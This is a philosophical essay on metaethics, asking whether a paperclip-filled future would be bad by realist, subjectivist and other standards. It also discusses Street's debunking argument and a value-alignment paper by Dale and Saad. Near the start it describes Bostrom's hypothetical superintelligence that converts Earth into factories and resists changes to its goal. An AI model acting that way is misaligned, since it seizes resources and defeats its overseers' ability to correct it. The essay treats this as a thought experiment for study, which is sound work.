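# Would a World of Paperclips Be Bad? On Judging Futures Whose Values Are Not Ours

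## The paperclip world and the question it raises

Metaethics is the study of whether moral and other value judgements can be true, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. One problem in the field is how to judge a far future that contains nothing people alive today care about, but whose inhabitants are content with it. Many people would call such a future bad, but it is harder to say what could make that judgement correct. The candidates are facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the values people have now, the values people will have then, and whatever follows from the standpoint of each being that values something.

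A common example of a future whose values are not ours is a world devoted to making paperclips. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence (a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers might build one by making a mistake in designing its goals. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist attempts to change its goal. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists the paperclip goal alongside counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever. He calls such goals "bizarre by our lights" and uses them to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, his claim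 that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

The phrase "by our lights" leaves open whether the goal is bizarre by any other standard. Bostrom did not need to settle that, because he was writing about how such machines would behave, and he noted that his thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts. The example therefore does not depend on a metaethical position. It is useful to metaethics mainly because hardly anyone is attached to paperclips, whereas people would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong in a universe filled with chess or prayer.

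### Three versions of the paperclip world

Bostrom's story leaves open whether anyone in the paperclip world is pleased with the paperclips. He wrote of the inner conscious life of an artificial mind "if it has one". The answer greatly changes what we are judging, so it is best to separate three cases.

In the *empty world* there are paperclips and the machinery that makes them, and no conscious beings at all. What this version isolates is the absence of minds. Someone who thinks it bad need have nothing against paperclips in particular, and a universe of gravel might strike the same person as equally bad. (Whether a machine that pursues a goal without experiencing anything thereby *values* that goal is a further question. If it does, the empty world has a valuer in it after all.)

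In the *contented world*, conscious beings unrelated to us want paperclips above all and are glad to have them. Nobody deceives them, and they do not suffer. Any remaining objection to this world has to rest on their alien values.

In the *reshaped world*, the inhabitants are our own descendants, whose values have changed over time until they endorse paperclips. Judging this world means assessing the change itself. The change might be deliberate. Bostrom listed fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. It might also be slow and largely unplanned. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom observed that people often seem happy to let their final values drift. His example was someone who decides to have a child, does not yet particularly value that child, and expects to come to value it for its own sake. Few would call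 the parent's later love a corruption. A change of values is therefore not objectionable merely because it is a change, and a critic of the reshaped world has to explain how its change differs from the one a parent goes through.

In the original story, the machine that turns the Earth into factories presumably kills everyone on it, which is bad by almost any standard, whatever the factories make. We want to judge only the resulting world and, in the reshaped case, how its people came to like it. We therefore assume that in the empty and contented worlds humanity died out earlier from an unrelated cause, and that in the reshaped world nobody killed anyone.

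### Four questions that are easy to run together

Saying that a world is bad *for someone* is different from saying that it is simply bad. The empty world has no inhabitants, so if it is bad, then either it is bad without being worse for anyone, or it is bad for people outside it, such as earlier generations whose hopes came to nothing. The contented world may be very good for its inhabitants, at least on theories that base welfare on satisfaction. An observer could grant that and still think it a pity that the universe turned out that way. The reply that "nobody there minds" answers this observer only if we also assume that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, which is itself a contested claim about value.

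People can also disagree about value at two levels. The usual labels, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are "first-order" for theories about which things are right or good and "second-order" for metaethics. People can agree at one level and disagree at the other. Two hedonists, who both think that pleasure is the only good thing, will agree that the empty world is worth nothing and that the contented world may be worth a great deal. But one may regard this as a fact about the universe and the other as a consequence of human attitudes. Similarly, two people who both believe in objective value may disagree about the contented world. So belief in objective value does not by itself imply that a paperclip world is bad.

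The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes metaethics as stepping back from such first-order disputes to examine what the parties take for granted. It reports that some metaethicists think their work makes no substantive moral assumptions and has no practical implications, but expresses doubt that any recognisable view about the nature of ethics could achieve this. The paperclip case gives some support to that doubt, because on certain metaethical views the value of a future depends on who lives in it and what they want, which comes close to settling whether a paperclip world would be bad.

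Judging a future to be bad is different from having the right to prevent it. A man may think that his neighbour is wasting his life and have no right to stop him. Equally, a people might be entitled to defend its way of life against a successor that would be no worse overall. Bostrom argues in his 2003 paper that an agent with a clear top goal will generally not choose to become an agent that wants something else, because it judges its options by its present goal, which the change would make less likely to come about. He was writing about superintelligences and allowed that the argument may not apply to humans, who often have no identifiable top goal. Where it does apply, it applies whatever the goal is, so a paperclip maker has the same reason to resist acquiring a love of music as a music lover has to resist acquiring a love of paperclips. Our willingness to fight to keep our values is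 therefore no evidence that the alternative is worse.

Last, a judgement might be true when we make it and false when they do. The truth of "It is raining here", for example, depends on where the speaker is. According to the simple form of relativism described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, moral claims behave similarly, so "Stealing is morally wrong" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. The entry treats relativism as separate from the question of whether moral facts depend on attitudes. Someone could hold that different duties bind different castes and that the universe is objectively arranged that way, which would make him both a relativist and a believer in objective moral facts.

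An example from the same entry helps with the other question, whether value depends on attitudes. A diamond is carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it would no longer be worth $1,000 if everybody thought it worth less. If we extend the example to a society with no use for diamonds, we could give the diamond's worth there as today's price or as that society's. Attitude-dependent views of value face the same choice. On the *fixed reading*, "bad" always refers to the attitudes the speakers actually have now, whatever time or world they are judging. On the *flexible reading*, it refers to the attitudes of those who live in the time or world being judged. The fixed reading lets us truly call the contented world bad while its inhabitants, speaking from their own attitudes, truly call it good. On the flexible reading, the contented world is good no matter who is judging it.

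### The puzzle

If we judge a future by our own values, the verdict against paperclips looks parochial. The inhabitants of the contented world could apply the same test to a future full of friendship and music, and judge it a waste of wire. The test favours our verdict over theirs only because we are the ones applying it. It also has trouble with a case from Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which a superintelligence brings about a future we might now judge desirable, but which turns out to be a "false utopia" where things essential to human flourishing have been lost for good. If present approval can go wrong in this way, it cannot be the whole of what makes a future good. A defender of the test will want to replace our snap approval with a more considered judgement, and will then have to say how considered it must be.

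If we judge a future by the values of the people living in it, any future they approve of passes. The contented world and the reshaped world both pass, however their people came to approve. One way to secure a good future would then be to leave the world as it is and change its inhabitants until they liked it. The test also can't be applied to the empty world, where nobody approves or disapproves of anything, and which many people consider the worst of these worlds.

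An appeal to facts independent of everyone's attitudes avoids both results, but its defenders have to explain what such facts are, how anyone finds out about them, and why they should matter to what anyone does. And if the facts do not depend on what we think, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism points out, all of us could be mistaken about them. Paperclips could turn out to be what matters, and human beings could have overlooked it. Most people would find that absurd, but the independence of the facts does not rule it out.

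### Five positions

*Realism* is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone values or would value. On this view, the paperclip world can be bad no matter how much its inhabitants approve of it, though a realist who thinks contentment is good might think fairly well of the version whose inhabitants are content.

According to *subjectivism*, what is good or bad depends on the attitudes of some person or group. All three versions appear to be bad on the fixed reading, given what we now care about, but the contented and reshaped worlds are good on the flexible reading.

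*Constructivists* hold that truths about reasons and value are whatever follows from a valuing being's practical standpoint. That standpoint consists of all the being's values and its judgements about what it has reason to do. The paperclip world would then seem bad from most human standpoints and good from its inhabitants' standpoint, unless valuing anything at all commits every valuing being to some of the same conclusions.

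According to *expressivists*, calling something bad expresses an attitude to it and does not describe a fact. A. J. Ayer, in an early version of the view, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, we can sincerely condemn the paperclip world while its inhabitants sincerely praise it, and neither side seems to have missed a fact.

*Error theorists* think that moral judgements are claims about moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so the judgements are all false. An atheist similarly thinks that claims that God loves us are false because there is no God. On this view, "The paperclip world is morally bad" is false, and so is "The paperclip world is morally good".

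Other authors define these terms differently. The encyclopedia entry on anti-realism groups constructivists with everyone else who thinks that moral facts exist but are not objective, and it reserves "subjectivism" for the narrower claim that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitudes. It also distinguishes minimal realism, which only denies expressivism (or "noncognitivism", the entry's wider term) and error theory, from robust realism, which adds that the moral facts are objective. Realism as defined above is the robust kind.

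### What philosophers believe

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported a survey they carried out in late 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. A question headed "Morality" offered five views, two of them realist. Naturalist realists identify moral properties with ordinary features of the world, such as a tendency to produce happiness. Non-naturalist realists think moral properties are something beyond anything natural science would recognise. About 1,020 people answered this question, and they could endorse more than one view.

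| View | Respondents | Accept or lean toward it | Endorse it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 324 | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 272 | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 213 | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 109 | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 54 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Other | 119 | 11.6% | – |

Subjectivism was not among the options, so subjectivists had to choose "other" or a neighbouring view. The figures therefore don't show how many philosophers hold the position that the puzzle challenges most. On a more general question, which about 1,700 people answered, 62.1% favoured moral realism and 26.1% favoured moral anti-realism. But "realism" covers a range of views, and some of the 62% may accept only the minimal kind.

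The sample is also skewed. More than half of those who completed the survey worked in the United States. Only about a sixth were required to answer the "Morality" question, so most of the answers came from people who chose to go beyond the required fifty questions. The survey shows what philosophers think, and they may be wrong. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

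It is also uncertain how far opinions about morality carry over to the paperclip world. Much of morality concerns how people should act, whereas the complaint against a universe of paperclips is largely that nothing in it is worth having. Realism had a wide lead in the survey's question on morality, but not in its questions on other kinds of value. On aesthetic value, 43.5% favored the objective view and 40.6% the subjective one. On the meaning of life, 32.1% favored the objective view and 33.0% the subjective one, while another 16.1% thought that there was no such thing.

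## Realism: bad whatever anyone comes to value

Realists claim that a paperclip world can be bad however much its inhabitants like it. This goes further than saying that people can be wrong about what is good, which many rival views also allow. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) describes one such view, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she had one in reflective equilibrium, that is, once she had brought all her judgements into line with one another and with the facts. On that view she may be mistaken today, but only by the standard of what she herself would judge in reflective equilibrium. Realists hold that at least some truths about value do not depend on any attitude that anyone has, or would have after reflection.

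Attitudes can still be part of what a realist judges. In Street's example, the claim that Hitler was morally depraved is true partly because of what he valued, and it would have been false if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists deny that anyone's opinion of Hitler, including his own, helps make the claim true. Similarly, the contentment of people in the paperclip world may count in its favour, but their opinion that paperclips are worth making doesn't help make them worth making.

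### Why a change of values makes no difference

Realists think that value, like arithmetic, does not depend on what people believe or approve of. If a government taught every child that seven and five make eleven, and after a century nobody remembered otherwise, seven and five would still make twelve. Likewise, a programme that led everyone to approve of paperclips might make people happier, but it would not make paperclips any more worth having. Realists therefore do not have to settle whose attitudes count, at what date, or how people came by them, the questions that make the reshaped world so awkward for subjectivists.

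Enoch argues in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* that most of us already think about morality this way. One of his tests starts from a joke in which a child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for the child, is that he dislikes it. But it isn't funny when a man says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would then have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch takes this as a sign that we don't regard the wrongness of slavery as a matter of our own likes and dislikes. Another test is whether something would still be true if our practices and beliefs were different. Top hats would be in fashion if we all wore them, but smoking would still cause cancer if we all thought it harmless. Enoch argues that gender-based discrimination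 would likewise still be wrong if we all approved of it.

The paperclip version of the joke is harder to judge. Someone might say she is glad not to live in the reshaped world, because she would then love paperclips, and paperclips are worthless. Some people will think this resembles the remark about slavery, and others the one about spinach. Enoch leaves the case of musical taste as an exercise for his readers, and the complaint against paperclips may be closer to that case than to slavery. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers are much more evenly divided about aesthetic value than about morality.

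Enoch doesn't claim that his tests prove realism. Many religious believers would say that their doctrines would remain true if everybody stopped believing them. That shows what it would take for the doctrines to be true, but not whether they are. The question about different practices also fails to separate realism from subjectivism on the fixed reading. If "wrong" refers to the attitudes we actually have now, then discrimination would still have been wrong in a society that approved of it, because our attitudes condemn it. Street discusses this move, which philosophers call rigidifying, but doesn't count it as realism. The other society could do the same with its own word "wrong", and then neither society would be mistaken, whereas a realist thinks at least one of them is.

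### Enoch's argument from deliberation

A positive case for realism has to give some reason to think that the independent truths exist. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch (2013) defends what he calls robust realism, the view that there are objective truths about what we should do. These truths do not reduce to natural facts, which are roughly the kind the sciences study. For example, he thinks that people ought to care how their own lives will go in future, and that it is wrong to humiliate others. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, Enoch (2007) says that when our inquiries succeed, we discover such truths rather than create them.

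A standard complaint about non-natural truths is that they explain nothing. A full account of why people condemn humiliation would mention upbringing, sympathy and perhaps evolution, but it would seem not to need the fact that humiliation is wrong. Enoch argues that deliberation requires such facts, even if explanation does not, and that this justifies us in believing in them. He borrows this approach from the philosophy of mathematics, where some philosophers argue that we should believe in numbers because science cannot do without them.

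The argument begins with what it is like to make up one's mind. A shopper choosing between two kinds of chocolate is asking what she likes. A woman wondering whether it would be wrong to have an abortion seems to be asking about something that does not depend on her preferences, much as the buyer of a hybrid car may ask whether human activity warms the planet. McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, set out the reasoning in steps:

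1. Some projects are *intrinsically indispensable*, which means that it is not rationally acceptable to give them up. Deciding what to do is one of them.
2. Something is *instrumentally indispensable* to a project if getting rid of it would undermine or weaken the reasons we had for engaging in the project at all. (Sleep does not count. Scientists need it, but it merely enables them to do their work.)
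3. If treating a way of forming beliefs as trustworthy is instrumentally indispensable to an intrinsically indispensable project, then we are justified in relying on it.
4. Treating the commitments we make in deliberation as trustworthy is instrumentally indispensable to deciding what to do.
5. When we deliberate, we commit ourselves to the existence of irreducibly normative truths. So we have some justification for believing in them, which further argument could still defeat.

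McPherson and Plunkett mainly attack the third step. They imagine Hallie, who believes against all the evidence that she sings exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey. A demon tells her that it will torture every sentient being if she gives up this belief. Hallie now has an overwhelming practical reason to keep it, but no better evidence about her voice. They think the standards for justified belief must have some positive connection with truth, and that being unable to deliberate without a belief does not provide one. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, also rejects the analogy and argues that we could accept arguments from explanation without accepting arguments from deliberation. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by appealing to inquiry, which has a more obvious connection with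 truth than deliberation does. Kelley claims that creatures like us need to believe in robust normative facts to inquire successfully.

The objection is serious. Even if nobody could deliberate without believing that the future was wholly open, that belief could still be false. McPherson and Plunkett also doubt that deliberation commits anyone to truths of Enoch's kind, and it is easy to imagine a subjectivist struggling with a decision while believing that the answer depends on what she cares about most deeply. But if the argument succeeds, it succeeds for anyone who deliberates. A resident of the contented world deciding whether to give her life to wire-drawing or to quality control wants to know what she really ought to do. She has the same justification as we do for thinking there is an answer, and she will look for it in considerations about paperclips.

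### Parfit on future agony

Derek Parfit's argument in *On What Matters* (2011) is narrower, and its force is easier to feel. His target is the view that all our reasons for acting come from our present desires, or from the desires we would have now after fully informed deliberation. He imagines someone who knows that a future event will put him in agony. Even after ideal deliberation this man has no desire to avoid the agony, and no other desire that the agony would frustrate. On the view in question he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks that he obviously has one, and that the view is therefore false. (Parfit's better-known case, of a man who is indifferent to agony only if it will come on a Tuesday, raises the further question of whether such a pattern of concern could be coherent.)

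A subjectivist can answer that the man will want the agony to stop once it begins, and that future desires give us reasons now. This would save a form of subjectivism, but it concedes much of what Parfit wanted, since a person's reasons would no longer depend on his present desires.

Street argues that pain supports realism less than realists hope. If pain is just a certain kind of sensation, a patient with a broken leg might take a drug that made him enjoy it. He would have other reasons to let the leg heal, but it seems implausible that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to stop it. But if a sensation counts as pain only when the creature having it is unreflectively averse to it, its badness depends on an attitude. A realist like Parfit could fairly reply that agony does involve intense dislike, much as depravity involves having certain values. His argument requires only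 that the agony be bad for the man whether or not he cares about it beforehand or judges it to be bad.

Agony is therefore a good example of something that might remain bad even if people's outlook changed. If our descendants became indifferent to their own future agony, they would apparently still have a reason to avoid it. But the example does not show that the contented world would be bad, because we have assumed that nobody suffers there.

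### Value as a natural fact

Some realists are naturalists, who think that facts about value are natural facts, in something like the way that water is H2O. The best-known are the Cornell realists, who include Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink. They hold that moral facts have effects, so Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did. They do not expect anyone to translate "good" into the vocabulary of physics or psychology. According to Street, Sturgeon and Brink think we find out which natural facts are moral by developing our best moral theory alongside our best theory of the rest of the world.

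Boyd compared goodness with health and suggested that it consists of a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and artistic expression, together with whatever makes these things support one another. This makes moral knowledge somewhat less mysterious, since people can plainly learn what meets human needs. It is less clear what the view implies about beings with other needs. Suppose that the people of the contented world need paperclips as we need friendship. Their world may be excellent if goodness is whatever meets the needs of the beings concerned. If goodness is what meets *human* needs, their world is poor, but they may reasonably ask why our needs should set the standard for them.

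Some naturalists are not realists in the relevant sense. Peter Railton identifies a person's own good, roughly, with what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Suppose Ann's good includes a long life, but her attitudes then change so much that even a fully informed Ann would not want herself to want one. On Railton's account, a long life is no longer part of her good. Street classes this account as antirealist because changing Ann's attitudes is enough to change what is good for her. A naturalist who holds that the paperclip world is bad whatever its people value has to say that the same natural facts would have constituted goodness even if everyone had valued something else.

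### What realism leaves open

Even if all these arguments work, they show only that there is a correct answer to whether the paperclip world is bad. To conclude that it is, a realist also needs a premise about what is good, and which premise she needs depends on the version of that world she is judging.

For the empty world, she might start from the premise that nothing has value except in the lives of conscious beings. The empty world then contains nothing good or bad, so its value is zero. To call it bad, she has to add that it is bad when good things that could have existed do not, or else mean only that it is worse than other futures we might have had. G. E. Moore would have rejected her premise. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he asked readers to compare a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and held that it was better for the beautiful one to exist.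 A follower of Moore could call the empty world bad because it is ugly, but would have to judge it less harshly if the paperclips were beautifully arranged.

The contented world is the hardest to condemn. A realist who is also a hedonist will think it good, and perhaps better than ours. So will a realist who thinks it an objective fact that it is good for people to get what they want. She reaches the same verdict as a subjectivist on the flexible reading, though for a different reason. On her view, a change in what people want *does* change which things are good for them. A realist can find fault with this world only if some things, such as friendship, knowledge or beauty, are worth having whether or not anyone wants them, and this world lacks them. Our description leaves open whether it does, since beings who want paperclips above all might still be loyal colleagues and know a great deal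 about metals. A harsher premise is that pleasure in something worthless is itself worthless, which would cancel the one clear merit of the contented world. Many people would accept a similar claim about pleasure in cruelty, but it is much less obvious about pleasure in paperclips.

The same premises would support an objection to how people live in the reshaped world. An objection to how they *came* to live that way needs a premise about the change. It could be that losing the ability to appreciate what is valuable is bad for people. Or it could be that altering people's values by means that bypass their judgement is wrong, which is closer to C. S. Lewis's argument against those who would condition later generations. A realist can naturally compare losing the ability to appreciate what is valuable to forgetting arithmetic, but the comparison fits only if people were right about what is valuable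 before the change.

If value does not depend on what we think, our descendants' coming to value paperclips could be an improvement. An eighteenth-century slaveholder who saw the present day would find that his descendants had abandoned some of his firmest convictions, and most of us think they were right to. A realist cannot exclude in principle that we are wrong about paperclips as he was wrong about slavery. (Whether reflection would lead a sufficiently clever paperclip-maker to the truth is a separate question.) She can reply that she finds this very hard to believe, and that her considered judgements about value are the best evidence she has. That reply is reasonable as long as those judgements are at least roughly reliable, but the best-known argument against realism is meant to show that, if realism is true, they are not.

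### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The argument starts from the empirical premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. Street lists some judgements that people accept across times and cultures, such as that we have a reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should treat well those who have treated us well. She then considers the opposite judgements, such as that we owe more to strangers than to our own children, or that we should harm those who have treated us well. Creatures with such values would have left few descendants, and hardly anyone has them. She adds that chimpanzees, too, seem to feel some pull towards helping other chimpanzees that have groomed them or shared food.

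In Street's account, selection acted on tendencies more basic than moral principles, so the account doesn't require genes for those principles. These were tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, and they influenced the judgements that people later reached through culture and reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street calls the evolutionary story speculative and says her conclusions depend on its being roughly right.

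A realist now has to say how the influence of selection is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. There are so many possible values that it would take extraordinary luck to end up with the true ones this way, so most of our value judgements are probably false. A realist may object that people have had thousands of years to correct their values through reflection. Street answers that we can only assess a value judgement by relying on others, so if selection distorted all of them, we have only been checking bad judgements against other bad judgements.

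Suppose that there is a relation, and that selection led us towards the truth. Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one, which she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring left more descendants because they tended to care for them, whether or not the judgement was true. Her account is simpler, because it does not need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because a creature that fails to notice a fire or a predator may die, but it is hard to see what would happen to a creature that failed to notice an irreducibly normative truth. Her account also explains more, including the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members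 of one's own group, which many people now reject as mistaken. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency, because those who had it helped relatives and people likely to return the help. A realist who agrees that the tendency is mistaken cannot explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a truth.

Street also considers the possibility that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. She replies that such a specialised ability is unlikely to be an accident, and that if it grew out of a simpler grasp of value, the realist must explain where that came from. She doesn't think Cornell realists escape the problem either. Selection may well have equipped us to detect many natural facts, but we would still be relying on our evolved judgements to decide which natural facts constitute goodness.

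Street concludes that realism is false. If value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, it is no surprise that what selection led us to value overlaps so much with what is valuable. But her argument would undermine our judgments about distant futures even if realism were true. The paperclip world might be objectively bad, and we would have no good reason to think so. Street points out that the problem is not specifically Darwinian, since any good causal explanation of our values would raise it. It therefore applies equally to people who love paperclips because of centuries of schooling, and they can raise it against our values just as we can raise it against theirs.

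### Can realists answer it?

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists need to explain how we come to know independent truths about value. He offers what philosophers now call a third-factor explanation, which connects our judgements with the truths through something linked to both. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so on this assumption they will tend to value something good, even though its goodness had no effect on them and their attitudes did not make it good. Reflection can then build on judgements that were roughly right to begin with.

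The explanation assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of judgement Street has called into question. Realists can answer that some circularity is unavoidable, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. That is true, but philosophers in the contented world could give the same kind of explanation. They would assume that paperclips are at least somewhat good, observe that some process produced beings who value paperclips, and conclude that the process led them to value something good and that their judgements are broadly reliable. If our explanation vindicates our values, it is hard to see why theirs does not vindicate their values. So the explanation may show that a realist who already trusts her values can consistently go on trusting them, but it gives her no advantage over someone who trusts different ones.

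The third-factor explanation is also too narrow for the paperclip case. The contented beings survive well, so we can't infer from the goodness of survival whether a universe of paperclips is worse than a universe of concerts.

Other realists defend the idea that selection tracked the truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that this is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed, and that the three main objections to it are flawed. Even if our ancestors did benefit from recognising truths about how to treat one another, it would not follow that selection made them sensitive to the value of remote futures that they never had to choose between.

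Another reply appeals to mathematics. Selection presumably shaped our capacity for arithmetic as well, and numbers, if they exist, do not cause anything. Yet hardly anyone concludes that seven and five probably do not make twelve. If Street's argument would also discredit arithmetic, it may be flawed. Richard Joyce, who has his own evolutionary argument against morality, thinks the two cases differ because arithmetical beliefs are useful only if they are true. Someone who is running from three lions, sees two give up, and slows down because he thinks none are left will probably be killed. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge* (2012), replied that the runner's safety depends on a fact about lions, and that one lion would still be left even if numbers did not exist.

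Clarke-Doane's point makes the parallel between mathematics and value closer than it first appears, but it does not show whether we should be realists about both or about neither. A philosopher impressed by Street might reject realism about numbers too. Mathematicians can also accept rival systems in a way that would not suit a realist about value. When two geometries start from different axioms, a mathematician can say that each correctly describes its own kind of space. If we said that paperclips are good in one system of value and music is good in another, we would have given up the claim that one of the two futures is really better.

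### Which values to pass on

People who can influence their successors' values may have to act before philosophers have settled any of this. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider this problem for artificial intelligence, where anyone who wants a powerful system to act on appropriate values has to decide which values those are. They explain debunking with an example inspired by Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the influence of natural selection on our beliefs about value undermines their justification in the same way.

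Some of these arguments have limited targets, such as egoism, retribution or our preference for our own species. Others are global, such as the "Ambitious" argument described by Dale and Saad, which concludes that our values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". If it were sound, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to pass on. Telling a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because the judgement that it should do so would be equally suspect. Dale and Saad think global arguments are probably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to overhaul most of what one believes. But even an unsound argument may reasonably lower our confidence in one value, or oblige us to take seriously a moral view that we would otherwise have dismissed.

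Dale and Saad argue that abandoning realism does not remove the difficulty. Suppose moral truths depend on what people would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this belief after learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution counts against it on this view too.

Dale and Saad would rather have AI systems that revise their values too little in response to arguments for changing them than too much, as long as human overseers can correct the systems. They think that a powerful system that revises its values when it should not could do irreparable harm, whereas people may be able to correct a system that revises them too little. One way to arrange this would be to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that persuaded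 one member to do something terrible would probably fail to persuade the rest, so the parliament would do nothing. Their toy example has three copies of GPT-4, which the designers might tune to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and a defender of common-sense morality. Dale and Saad present the idea as a conjecture that needs experiments, and they concede that it is unattractive when waiting is as dangerous as acting.

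The preference for changing too little favors the values already in place, though it seems sensible. Anyone who holds it assumes that the values we would keep in the meantime are not disastrous, which is part of what a debunking argument calls into question. The preference would also appeal to whoever was in charge. If the people of the contented world followed it, they would build machines that were slow to give up on paperclips.

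## Subjectivism fixed to the values we have now

Realists have to explain how anyone could know about truths that don't depend on attitudes. Subjectivists avoid this problem because they make value depend on attitudes, which we have ordinary ways of finding out about. But they have to say whose attitudes count. The simplest answer is that ours do. On this view, when we call the paperclip world bad, we are judging it by what we care about now, even if its inhabitants care about something else.

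### Lewis's dispositional theory

David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, set out one of the most careful versions of subjectivism. Roughly, he thinks that values are what we are disposed to value. On his fuller formula, the values are all and only the things that we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and something can likewise be a value although nobody has valued it yet, perhaps because nobody has thought about it properly. Lewis therefore denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. He called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase quoted in Nolan (2021), *What Would Lewis Do?*

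Most of the added details answer questions that the formula raises. One question is what valuing is. Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, not simply to desire it, since a thoughtful addict may desire a drug and wish that he didn't. Another is what kinds of things can be values, which for our purposes are whole futures.

Lewis took the ideal conditions to be the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing that we are capable of. Someone who wonders whether life on a remote farm would be good should imagine it as vividly and completely as she can, including the mud and the winters, and see whether she then values it.

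This condition is harder to meet for the contented world than it looks. We tend to picture that world from outside, as a large quantity of paperclips. Full acquaintance would include what it is like to grow up wanting paperclips and to spend a lifetime making them well. Perhaps we would still feel that something was missing. But imagining a love of paperclips vividly enough might make us love them too, and then the theory would not give the verdict most people expect. It would also be hard to tell Lewis's ideal conditions from a conditioning programme.

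It also matters who "we" are. The group could be as small as the speaker alone or as large as the whole human race. Michael Smith (1989) went further and tied moral rightness to what all rational creatures would desire if they reasoned correctly. Nolan summarises Lewis as holding that what a person correctly claims is good depends on that person's attitudes. For now, let us assume that "we" means people alive today and that all of them would react to the paperclip world in the same way.

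Realists have to allow that paperclips might be what matters even if no human being would ever value them, however well she imagined them. Lewis's theory rules this out. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his claim that we ignore such possibilities when we investigate values, and that his theory explains why we do, because "no such possibility exists". She doubts that we ignore them. A person may care a lot about keeping her surroundings spotless and still doubt that spotlessness has great value. Lewis expected this kind of reply and asked for a detailed story in which some specific thing is a value that we are not disposed to value, or the reverse. Svavarsdóttir thinks theology can provide one. (A believer might hold, for example, that God made humility valuable and that human beings are too proud ever to warm to it.) She concludes that Lewis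 has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, although someone could still recommend it as a replacement for that concept.

### Two readings of the formula

Suppose human beings had evolved to value paperclips above everything else. Would paperclips then have been valuable? Under Lewis's formula, the answer depends on how we interpret the words "we would be disposed".

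"If the last election had gone the other way, the president would have been someone else" is true, because "the president" here refers to whoever would have held the office. The sentence becomes false if we change "the president" to "the *actual* president," which refers to the person who in fact won. That person would still have been the same person after losing. We use the office to pick out a person, and can then talk about that person in situations where he or she doesn't hold it. Philosophers call this fixing the reference. "Present" does for times what "actual" does for possibilities, so "the present president will be dead in 2150" is about someone alive today.

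We can do the same with attitudes:

- *Fixed reading:* a world is bad if and only if we, as we actually are now, would be disposed under ideal conditions to disvalue it.
- *Flexible reading:* a world is bad if and only if those who live in it would be disposed under ideal conditions to disvalue it.

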